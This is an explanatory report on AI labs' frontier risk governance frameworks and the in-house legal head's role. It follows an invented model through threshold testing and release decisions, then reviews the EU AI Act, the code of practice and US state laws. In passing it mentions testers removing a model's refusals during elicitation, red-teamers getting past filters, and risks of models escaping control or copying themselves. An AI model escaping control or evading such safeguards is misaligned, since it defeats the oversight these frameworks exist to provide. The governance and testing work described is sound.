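# AGI risk governance frameworks inside AI labs and the work of the legal head

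## What an AGI risk governance framework is

An AGI risk governance framework is an AI lab's written rules for finding, measuring and limiting the severe risks of its most capable models, and for deciding whether to train, use or release them. Severe risks are risks of harm on the scale of a biological attack or a long regional blackout. Most labs leave wrong answers, copyright and privacy to other policies, though a few, such as Cohere and Nvidia, include unlawful discrimination in the framework.

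The documents go by many names. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the concept in 2023 and has catalogued the documents since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy. METR's catalogues are the most convenient source on what these documents contain, but METR helped start the practice.

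### Doing without a definition of AGI

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The field has not agreed on a more precise definition, and people disagree about whether AGI must match an average person or an expert, whether physical work counts, and whether to judge it by test scores or by its effects on the economy. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that publishes its models for download, describes itself as a team "dedicated to exploring AGI" in its public account of how it trains them, but does not define the term there.

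Labs write their rules around particular dangerous capabilities, which they can at least try to measure. A rule that took effect once the lab had built AGI would be very hard to apply, and would probably apply too late, since a model could help someone break into a power company while still failing at plenty of things that people find easy. The coding company Magic calls its document an AGI Readiness Policy, but it covers specific dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy and sustain themselves, and, potentially, help with biological weapons.

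Such a list covers only the dangers someone has thought of. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that labs can adapt, therefore requires the lab to always analyse four risks and then search for others. The four are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek's list is nearly the same, but has chemical and biological risks in place of the wider weapons category.

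### Which models, and in whose hands

Frameworks apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Laws often define the category by the amount of computation used in training. The models that count as frontier change quickly. In January 2025, when Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed the field, DeepSeek had an open model that competed with OpenAI's o1, but o1 was already significantly weaker than its successor, o3.

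How a lab releases a model matters as much as what the model can do. A lab can keep the model on its own servers and let people use it through a website or an API, the interface by which other software sends it requests. The lab can then watch for abuse, block users and change the service quickly. Or it can publish the weights, the parameters that determine the model's output. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines open-weight models as those whose weights anyone may freely download, use and modify. Once the weights are published, the lab can't monitor how people use them or recall copies. *The problem with DeepSeek*, from the newsletter Transformer, gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually pulled, but copies still circulate.

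Internal use is a lab's own use of a model before release, or of a model it never releases. It carries risks because the lab may give an unreleased model access to its code, computers and safety research, and because a thief can steal weights that the lab never meant to publish. METR's template therefore sets some conditions that the lab must meet before its staff use a model.

### The cycle, followed through one model

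In this example, a lab is training a model called Heron. The lab, the model and its scores are invented. The rules come mostly from METR's template, which METR drew mainly from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR warns that the template's safeguards may not be sufficient.

The lab first identifies risks by writing down how Heron could contribute to large-scale harm. One of the template's scenarios is a ransomware campaign in which an AI system picks the targets, gets into their networks and evades the police. Such a pathway from model to harm is called a threat model. The lab has to consider what Heron can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it will have. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek makes a similar distinction between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to. A model's inclinations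 are much of the problem in loss of control, but they matter less for ransomware because a criminal supplies the intent.

A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which the framework requires a specified action. The template's threshold for cyberattacks is reached when a model can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Heron's lab adopts this threshold before seeing any scores, because a lab that already knows the score will be tempted to set the threshold just above it.

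The lab also needs a red line, an outcome or level of risk it will not accept. Unlike a threshold, which calls for more work when crossed, a red line rules out release. METR's template cites one proposal for a numerical limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Heron's lab states its limit in words, which makes it easier to agree on but harder to check a model against. The lab will not release any model that would let an unskilled criminal shut down a regional power grid.

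**Evaluate.** An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The template calls for lighter tests during development and a full assessment before release. The lighter tests might take place, for example, each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) doubles and before the model gets new tools. Heron solves 22% of the eight-hour challenges halfway through training and 41% at the end, which looks safe.

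The testers then give Heron better software tools, allow it several attempts and train it to stop refusing. It now solves 56%. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and the higher figure is the more relevant one because a determined attacker would do the same. METR found a commitment to elicitation in only seven of the twelve published policies.

Heron has crossed the threshold, but it is much harder to tell how many real attacks it would make possible. METR concedes that no clear mapping exists from benchmark scores to real-world harm, so the lab has to estimate that harm using scenarios, incident data and expert judgement.

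**Apply safeguards.** A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk. For a model in Heron's position the template requires:

- protection of the weights good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing them;
- identity checks on anyone who wants the advanced cyber capabilities, with requests from everyone else going to a weaker model;
- automated and human monitoring for criminal use, with bans and possibly a referral to the police;
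- training Heron to refuse harmful requests, plus filters on what goes in and what comes out.

The lab has to protect the weights before it develops a model that reaches the threshold, but the other measures can wait until outside release. The lab therefore needed to act when Heron scored 22% and was improving. This is why the template also includes forecasts of when models will reach each level.

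**Decide.** The lab estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards, and compares it with the red line. Heron has some residual risk because testers hired to attack its filters sometimes get past them. The safety margin is the gap between the residual risk and the red line. It has to be wide enough to allow for errors, because the evaluations may have missed some of Heron's abilities, users may find ways to improve the model after release, and the filters may fail more often than they did in testing. If the risk is unacceptable, under the template, the lab stops, adds safeguards and assesses again.

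Heron's lab decides to open the hosted service but withhold the weights, because its identity checks, monitoring and filters run on its own servers and would not be included in a download. DeepSeek applies the same reasoning in its policy. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek evaluates downloadable models and hosted services separately, and tests candidates for open release without the service's safeguards.

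**Monitor.** Four months later, an outside team writes software that lets Heron plan longer attacks, and its score rises to 70%. An assumption behind the release decision no longer holds, so the lab repeats the full assessment. It can restrict the service in the meantime or withdraw it, neither of which would be possible if it had published the weights.

**Revise.** Heron now exceeds the only cyber threshold in the lab's framework. The European code requires at least one level that the model has not reached, so the lab must add a higher one. The template also provides for a review at least once a year. Revision is normal. METR's *Published company policies*, for example, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. A new version can loosen the rules as well as tighten them, and readers can tell which only by comparing the texts.

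Real frameworks often lack parts of this cycle. All twelve policies in METR's 2025 survey had safeguards for release, some form of accountability and a provision for updates, but only nine had capability thresholds and only eight had conditions for halting development. A framework's title therefore doesn't guarantee that it includes every step.

### Three documents that people confuse

**The full internal policy** is the text that staff work from. It may name the decision-makers and describe tests and security measures in enough detail to help someone game the tests or steal from the lab, so a lab has decent reasons to keep parts of it private. But outsiders can infer very little from a lab's silence. In December 2025, Transformer complained that DeepSeek's documentation for its V3.2 model mentioned no safety testing before release, but conceded that DeepSeek might have done the tests without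 publishing the results. Three months earlier, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reported, citing one unnamed person, that the company ran such evaluations internally. The two accounts can both be true, and neither establishes what DeepSeek tested V3.2 for.

**The published version** is what the lab chooses to release, which may be the whole policy or a summary of it. Internal and published texts are easily confused, as press coverage of DeepSeek's December 2026 document shows. TechNode described it as a risk-management framework, and Yicai Global as an internal policy. The full Chinese title, given by IT之家, ends with the word for "summary" (摘要), which implies that a longer text exists. If the summary leaves out, say, the pass mark for a test, an outside reader can't tell whether the longer text contains one or DeepSeek never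 set one.

**The version a law requires** has content and an audience that the lab does not choose. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Because the lab must "comply with" its framework, its own promises become legal duties. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice also commit to a framework, but the regulator is a more important reader there. Under METR's template, which was written to fit the code, model reports go to the EU's AI Office and summaries go to the public "as necessary".

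A lab may use one text as both its voluntary statement and its legal filing. A regulator could then hold the lab to every hopeful sentence in it, which is a good reason to involve a lawyer when the engineers draft it. The framework sets the rules for all of the lab's models and is separate from a system card, which reports the tests and safeguards for one model.

### A short history

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI released a trial version of its own later that year. Google DeepMind followed in 2024, shortly before the AI summit in Seoul that May, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to evaluate their models for severe risks and act on the results. Four more companies signed later. The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) noted that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind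 had released detailed policies before signing. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* at one point listed six signatories that had yet to publish a framework, including the Chinese labs Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Governments began to bring the practice into regulation in 2025, with the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice on July 10 and California's SB 53 later that year. DeepSeek, which had earlier advertised for a legal head to help build such a framework, published the summary of its policy on its website on December 3, 2026.

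## What the legal head is hired to do

DeepSeek advertised for a legal head over a weekend in February 2025, one of at least six AGI-related jobs it posted. The legal head would "help" set up the company's system for managing AGI risks, and would "lead" its dealings with regulators, other public authorities and research institutes. The source for both duties is *DeepSeek has ambitions to develop general artificial intelligence (AGI)*, a summary by the Ukrainian technology site Mezha of a Bloomberg story about the Chinese posting.

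Single words are unreliable evidence here because the wording is two removes from the original. "Help" and "lead" suggest that the lawyer would contribute to the risk system but be in charge of outside contacts. That division is sensible, but it may partly reflect the translation. Even the rank varies between reports. Mezha refers to a head of legal, The Straits Times' *DeepSeek Goes on Hunt for Specialists in Frontier AI Field* (2025) to "a legal chief", and Asia Business Daily's *"AI Seondoo Ambition" DeepSeek Launches Aggressive Talent Acquisition Effort* to "chief legal officers".

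DeepSeek had fewer than 200 staff at the time and had recently advertised for a chief financial officer and a chief operating officer as well, so it probably had a small legal department or none. Whoever took the job would presumably have handled contracts, employment disputes and much else besides AGI.

It's unclear whether DeepSeek filled the post. The February stories came too early to name anyone. DeepSeek later promised to at least double every department, and The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) found openings in the legal team among the new vacancies. Those openings could mean that the team was growing or that the post was still vacant. 刘 lists legal among the teams with seats on the ethics committee that DeepSeek had set up by December 2026, but doesn't name any members.

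### What other labs ask for

Larger labs split the work among several lawyers. In 2026, OpenAI advertised for a compliance lawyer in San Francisco (OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance*) and a regulatory lawyer in Delhi or Mumbai (OpenAI's *Associate General Counsel, India*). Thinking Machines, a San Francisco lab founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, wanted a lawyer for AI governance and privacy, according to a job-board copy of its posting (hotfix.jobs' *Associate General Counsel, Advanced AI & Privacy*). All three jobs are probably more junior than DeepSeek's, so they are best treated as parts of the legal head's work.

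| Post | Main duties | Reports to | Experience asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, legal head (Mezha) | Help build a risk management system for AGI; lead contact with authorities and research institutes | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI, San Francisco | Lead compliance with online safety, platform and AI laws; design controls and escalation paths; support contact with regulators | Not stated; belongs to the AI Product Counsel team | 10+ years in-house or at technology-focused law firms; qualified to practise in California |
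| OpenAI, India | Analyse Indian law; develop policy positions; manage regulatory compliance; work on regulatory strategy with the Global Affairs team | Head of Legal, Asia-Pacific | 12+ years in law, policy or both |
| Thinking Machines (hotfix.jobs) | Build governance frameworks for training, release and monitoring; support safety research | Not stated | 10+ years, with expertise in product advice, AI regulation and privacy |

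These are expensive people. OpenAI offered $330,000 to $366,000 plus equity for the San Francisco job, and Thinking Machines $350,000 to $425,000.

Severe risk is a smaller part of the American jobs than one might expect. OpenAI names three laws in its San Francisco posting. Two of them, the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, deal largely with illegal and harmful content on online platforms. Only the third, the EU AI Act, has special duties for the most capable models. OpenAI doesn't mention its own Preparedness Framework in either posting, though other lawyers there may well work on it. The Thinking Machines job is closer to severe risk because it includes advising on release strategy, safety mitigations and research into model vulnerabilities. The company also wants a lawyer who can hold their own "in a conversation about model training pipelines", which is a good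 requirement for anyone who has to write rules about them.

Three labs can't stand for the whole industry, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the larger Chinese labs may divide the work differently.

A job advertisement is decent evidence of what skills a lab wanted on a given date, but much weaker evidence of why it wanted them. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, point out that Chinese labs have to reveal what expertise they're after if they want to hire the right people. They don't have to explain what the work is for. The Strategist, for example, found DeepSeek looking for engineers who could write exploit code and discover ways to attack real products, for a "Cybersecurity Special Project". DeepSeek gave no further details of the project's purpose.

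DeepSeek wanted a legal head to work on AGI risk in early 2025, when many companies did not. The reported duties don't show whether that lawyer could delay a release, see test results or speak to the board. Reporting lines would help answer this, but only one of the four posts has one listed.

### The working job

Some of the legal head's duties can be inferred from the job postings, and the rest from what a framework has to do. Heron, the hypothetical model that crossed its lab's threshold for cyberattacks, serves as an example.

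The legal head first has to work out which laws apply and what they mean for the lab. Statutes rarely settle borderline cases, such as whether giving Heron to fifty business customers for a trial counts as releasing it, or whether a cheaper version of Heron counts as a new model that needs its own assessment. The engineers need an answer they can act on, even when nobody knows yet how the law applies.

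The legal head then helps to draft commitments that the lab can keep. Suppose the engineers write that "only verified users can reach Heron's advanced cyber capabilities". This is false, because unverified users sometimes get past the filters. It is also a legal problem, because California's SB 53 makes the framework binding. A better version would commit the lab to require identity checks, to test every month how often people evade them, and to close the feature above a stated failure rate. A promise to take "appropriate measures" would be too vague, since the lab could hardly break it. The specific commitment is harder to write because someone has to find out what failure rate the lab can achieve.

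Public claims need similar care. Heron crossed the threshold only after the testers gave it better tools. If the press office announces that Heron "scored below our cyber threshold", it can cite a real test done without those tools, but the claim would mislead readers. The legal head should ask for the evidence behind every such claim and ask the testers whether there is a less flattering result.

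When the lab decides whether to release Heron, the legal head advises on whether the release would break a law, a contract or the framework, and on what consequences the lab might face if the release causes harm. Whether Heron is safe enough is a separate question, and a lawyer could only guess at the answer.

The legal head also responds to incidents. When outsiders publish software that makes Heron more dangerous, the legal head must find out whether a reporting deadline has started, tell staff to keep the relevant logs, and make sure the regulator and the public get the same facts. The legal head also represents the lab to authorities, though how much depends on the lab's size. OpenAI's San Francisco lawyer supports contact with regulators "as needed", and its lawyer in India shares the work with a Global Affairs team, while DeepSeek wanted its legal head to lead contact with authorities.

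### Where the lawyer's work stops

The legal head shares responsibility for the framework with others. The easiest way to see who does what is to follow one safeguard, such as Heron's identity checks.

The technical safety lead decides which capabilities are dangerous enough to need a check, and measures whether the check stops anyone. The legal head drafts the commitment and determines what personal data the lab may collect to carry it out. Compliance staff turn the commitment into a routine by training the support team, keeping the records and following up with people who skip steps. Some months later, internal audit samples accounts to see whether the checks happened, and reports to the board or its audit committee. The policy team talks to legislators about whether every lab should have to do the same.

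In practice, one job can combine legal, compliance and policy work. OpenAI asks its San Francisco lawyer to lead the design of compliance programmes and controls, which is as much compliance work as legal advice. Its India post combines compliance with developing policy positions, and the company will accept policy experience in place of some legal experience. Combining these roles saves money and can work well, but a lawyer who lobbies for a narrow reading of a rule may find it hard to give colleagues a neutral one.

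Small labs such as DeepSeek, which had only around 300 people in mid-2026, have to combine roles, but internal audit should stay separate. A legal head who designed the identity checks has an incentive to find that they work, so a lab that can't afford an audit team would do better to hire an outside firm.

### Whose lawyer?

A company's lawyer represents the company, not the chief executive, even if the chief executive hired the lawyer and sets the lawyer's bonus. In the United States, this principle appears in Model Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA's rules are templates, and each state adopts its own version.

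Suppose Heron's chief executive decides to publish the weights although the lab's framework forbids it. Rule 1.13 obliges the lawyer to act if they know that someone in the organisation is breaking, or intends to break, a legal obligation to the organisation, or a law in a way that others could attribute to the organisation. The conduct must also be likely to cause the organisation substantial injury. The lawyer must then do what is reasonably necessary in the organisation's best interest, which normally means referring the matter to someone higher up and, if it is serious enough, to the board.

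Where SB 53 applies, the chief executive's plan could break the law, and the lawyer may have to go to the board. Elsewhere, the plan might only break a voluntary promise. It could still be illegal for another reason, such as that the promise misled customers, but the lawyer would have to make that case first.

The injury Rule 1.13 refers to is injury to the organisation, so a release that was lawful, profitable and very dangerous to strangers might not trigger it. The lawyer could still object, since another ABA rule allows lawyers to raise moral and social considerations in their advice, but nobody would have to act on that advice.

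If the board refuses to act, confidentiality restricts what the lawyer can do next. The ABA's version of Rule 1.13 allows disclosure outside the organisation if the violation is clear and reasonably certain to cause the organisation substantial injury, but only as far as necessary to prevent that injury. A lawyer hired to investigate the alleged violation, or to defend the organisation against it, doesn't have this permission. ABA Rule 1.6 also allows a lawyer to reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious bodily harm. Its official commentary gives the example of toxic waste in a town's water supply, where people may fall ill only later. The drafters were presumably not thinking about a small chance of an enormous disaster, and it's hard to say whether one would qualify.

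California's version of Rule 1.13 is stricter than the ABA's. It still requires the lawyer to take the matter up to the board, but leaves out the ABA's permission to disclose it outside the company. The state's main exception to confidentiality covers criminal acts that the lawyer reasonably believes are likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. If the board insisted on a dangerous release that wasn't a crime, a lawyer with the California licence that OpenAI asks for could argue or resign but generally couldn't warn the public.

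Researchers should know before they confide in the legal department that its lawyers represent the company. If an engineer reports that a manager hid a bad test result, the lawyer may have to pass it on, and the company decides what happens to the information. The ABA rule requires the lawyer to explain who the client is when the company's interests may conflict with the engineer's.

In China, many in-house lawyers at private companies work without a practising licence, because Chinese law has traditionally tied the licence to a law firm. The Ministry of Justice has a separate certificate for company lawyers (公司律师), aimed mainly at state-owned enterprises. A lawyer with neither the licence nor the certificate is, for most purposes, an ordinary employee whose duties come from the employment contract and general law. The Company Law imposes duties of loyalty and diligence on senior managers,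 but a legal head may count as one only if the company's articles of association include the post. China also has no close counterpart to Rule 1.13 or to American legal privilege.

A legal head at DeepSeek would therefore depend mostly on the company's own rules for any right to take a matter above an executive. 刘 reports that legal has a seat on the ethics committee, which would help somewhat. In either country, if the founder controls the board, an appeal to the board may in effect be an appeal to the founder.

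### Who should own the framework

The owner of a framework proposes changes to it and answers to the board for whether the lab follows it. There is a good case for giving this role to the legal head. A general counsel usually has access to the chief executive and the board, and people are used to hearing "no" from the legal department. Maintaining a framework also takes habits that lawyers have, such as noticing when a document uses "will" in one place and "may" in another, keeping old versions and meeting deadlines. Once the law obliges a lab to follow its framework, it seems sensible to give responsibility for the text to someone who has had to defend one in front of a regulator.

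The main objection is that a lawyer's job is to protect the company, which is different from protecting everyone else. Heron scored 56% against a threshold of 50%. Raising the threshold to 60% might well remove the legal problem, but Heron would be just as dangerous as before. A lawyer worried mostly about liability might also discourage tests that could produce an embarrassing record, or turn every firm commitment into something the lab "may consider". None of this requires bad faith, since careful lawyers do the same for clients in many other industries.

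The more closely liability follows harm, the more a legal head who protects the lab from lawsuits also prevents harm. If an attack could clearly be traced to the lab, avoiding lawsuits and avoiding attacks are nearly the same goal. The link is weaker when a criminal uses downloaded weights and nobody can tell which model helped. It is also weaker for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. A lab worth $50 billion has roughly as much to lose from a $100 billion catastrophe as from a $1 trillion one. Liability is therefore a poor guide to the severe risks that are the framework's whole subject.

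Speed is another pressure. OpenAI wants its San Francisco lawyer to develop processes that "enable teams to move quickly while managing risk responsibly". This is reasonable to ask of a product lawyer, but someone whose performance review depends on helping teams move quickly shouldn't be solely responsible for a document whose purpose is sometimes to stop the product.

Giving the technical safety lead sole ownership also causes problems, because researchers can write promises the lab can't keep and may have little standing outside their own department. It is probably best to divide ownership. The technical safety lead would own the thresholds and risk estimates, the legal head would own the wording and legal analysis, and neither could change the other's part alone. They would take disagreements to the board. This is slower and lets each blame the other, so the lab should still name one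 person to answer for the whole document. DeepSeek has spread the work further, with a committee that, according to 刘, both supervises the risk policy and carries it out. If Bloomberg's reported wording is accurate, the legal head was only meant to "help" build the system, which seems about the right role.

### An illustrative first year

This example list is for a lab like Heron's, with a few hundred staff and a draft framework. The dates are guesses, and a lab about to release a model would need to move several of them earlier.

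- **Month 1:** a register of every safety promise the lab has made, including those in interviews and customer contracts, with the name of the person who keeps each one. Some promises will have no one.
- **Month 2:** a short memo on which laws apply, when each takes effect, and which questions remain open.
- **Month 3:** an escalation rule, approved by the board, that allows the legal head to go to the board directly and requires the chief executive to inform the board before dismissing the legal head.
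- **Month 5:** a revised framework, written with the technical safety lead. Every commitment has a trigger, an owner and a record that would show whether the lab kept it.
- **Month 6:** a rule that nobody publishes a claim about safety until a member of the testing team has confirmed the evidence.
- **Month 7:** an incident plan with legal deadlines and phone numbers, followed by a practice run on a weekend.
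- **Month 8:** a log of contacts with authorities that records what the lab told them and what it promised to send.
- **Before the next major release:** written legal advice that states which facts it takes from the technical team, so that everyone can see what changes if those facts turn out to be wrong.
- **Month 12:** a report to the board on every promise the lab missed during the year, with the supporting records handed to internal audit or an outside firm.

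## Finding which European and American laws apply

The legal head's memo on applicable law starts with how much computation the lab used to train its largest model, how much revenue it had last year, and where people use its models. The location of its headquarters matters less than one might expect, because a lab in Hangzhou or Toronto can owe duties to the European Commission and to three American states without having an office in the EU or those states.

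Training computation is a crude measure of danger, but a lab can estimate it before training starts, when it can only guess at the finished model's abilities. The European legal threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and the American one is 10²⁶, so some models fall under the European rules alone.

### The AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so a lab that trains efficiently can't assume it is exempt.

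Article 55 gives the lab four duties. It must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and document the results;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Article 55 doesn't mention a framework. The lab also has the duties Article 53 places on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless they have systemic risk. That limit on the exemption matters more to DeepSeek, which releases open weights, than to most labs.

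These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, although models on the EU market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the lab to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Withdrawing an open-weight model could stop further downloads from the lab's own page but do little else.

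Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a lab that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a lab that gives the Commission misleading information, even through carelessness, or refuses it access to a model.

These articles and amounts come from the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. The legal head should check them against the current consolidated text and put that version's date on the memo.

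### What signing the code changes

The EU's code of practice turns those four short duties into procedures. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the text in an unofficial online edition. By signing the Safety and Security chapter, a lab makes ten commitments:

1. Adopt a state-of-the-art framework, put it into practice, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
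2. Identify the model's systemic risks through a structured process and write scenarios for each.
3. Analyse each risk, using evaluations, outside information, risk estimates and monitoring after release.
4. Set criteria for acceptable risk, judge the model against them, and decide on that basis whether to go on developing, selling or using it.
5. Apply safety measures throughout the model's life.
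6. Protect the model and its infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
7. Send the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market, and keep the report current.
8. Define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, give those people enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.
9. Track, document and report serious incidents.
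10. Keep records of all this, and publish summaries of the framework and model reports as necessary.

The first commitment uses the phrase "state-of-the-art", and the code's definition, which METR quotes, requires a lab to go beyond best practice. A framework that met this standard in 2025 may fall short in 2027 even if the lab hasn't changed it, so someone at the lab has to keep reading other labs' frameworks.

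The security commitment doesn't cover a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would have little reason to steal it. It also stops applying to any model once the lab publishes the weights. A lab that plans an open release therefore has to guard the weights until release day, unless a more capable model can already be downloaded. These exceptions are only in the code, and the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 still applies.

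Signing the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary. The code promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way would. But following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory could complete every step and the Commission could still find its evaluations too weak.

A lab that doesn't sign the code still has all four duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to meet them. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. For a lab with a small legal team, signing is probably easier than designing a comparable system and persuading the Commission that it is comparable. The tradeoff is that signing gives the Commission a list of ten things to check.

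### Three state laws with mostly the same text

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share long identical passages (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). DLA Piper (2026) found that where the California and New York laws differ, Illinois generally adopted the more robust version.

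All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Whoever trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small lab that belongs to a big technology company counts as large.

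| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the lab "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how the lab "handles" the same ten topics | How the lab "approaches" the same ten topics |
| Disclosure statement about the company and its owners | Not required | From January 1, 2027, renewed at least every two years | From January 1, 2027, renewed at least every year |
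| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The ten topics include thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and risks from the lab's own use of its models. A framework that follows the European code will already cover most of them. METR revised its template in November 2025 to address both the code and SB 53.

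None of the three laws sets a level of risk at which a lab must stop. They require the lab to explain its thresholds, but those thresholds could be very high. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, is meant to address this by setting minimum standards for frameworks.

#### What the lab has to publish

A large frontier developer publishes its framework on its website and reviews it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

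Each new model also needs a transparency report by the day of release. The basic report is short and covers details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can contain all of this. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.

The lab can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The lab must comply with the whole framework, presumably including any commitments it redacted.

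Large developers send some material only to the state, including summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, which are due every three months unless they have arranged another schedule. The laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents, and those in California and Illinois protect staff who report dangers. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

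#### Borderline cases

Giving Heron to fifty business customers for a trial may count as releasing it, depending on the trial's main purpose. Under all three statutes, a lab deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The trial probably falls under this exception if the customers are reporting faults to Heron's engineers, but probably not if they are paying to run their businesses on it.

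A cheaper version of Heron needs its own transparency report if it is a new model or a "substantially modified" one. The lab has to explain in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial, so the legal head and the engineers should settle this before a cheaper version exists. The Commission, by contrast, treats later development from the same large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to guidance that METR quotes. The cheaper Heron would then not be a new model in Europe, but the lab would have to keep assessing it.

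#### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The state laws cover a narrower set of dangers than the European code. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight".

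Because of the definition's wording on oversight, an attack on a power company counts if a criminal orders it and leaves Heron to carry it out alone, but may not count if the criminal directs each step, even though the blackout would be just as long. The states' list also omits large-scale manipulation, one of the four risks that METR's template always covers. A framework that covered only what California requires therefore wouldn't be enough for Europe.

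These laws define a "frontier AI framework" as the lab's protocols for catastrophic risk. A promise about manipulation in the same document may therefore not be enforceable under these laws, though a lab would be unwise to rely on that.

#### Who is within reach

In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring interprets the laws as covering any developer whose models users in the three states can access, which would include every major lab in the world. The firm counts only a handful of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations so far, but cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

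Crowell & Moring's reading is plausible but goes a little beyond the statute's text. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and SB 53 has no comparable clause. The New York law clearly covers a hosted service with customers in Manhattan. Its reach is less clear when a foreign lab publishes weights and someone else runs a copy on a server in Buffalo, because the model is arguably operating in New York but the lab isn't operating it. DeepSeek would face this question if it met the computation and revenue tests, and an attorney general might then struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets.

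A lab that avoided the three states would give up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to lawmakers' estimates reported in Dougherty (2026).

#### Who pays the penalties

Smaller frontier developers also have to publish basic transparency reports, disclose incidents to regulators and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. A lab with $400 million in revenue that ignored these duties would break the law but not face those penalties, though it might still be liable under other statutes.

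New York and Illinois also expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations of their acts. California lets only its attorney general seek civil penalties but, as Wilson Sonsini notes, does not expressly bar private lawsuits.

#### Checking for amendments

The legal head should read the latest text of a statute and not last year's summary, because amendments can change both the penalties and who is covered. The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). The 2025 version had penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendment cut both by 90%. The amendment also replaced the definition of a large developer, which had been based on computation, with California's revenue test.

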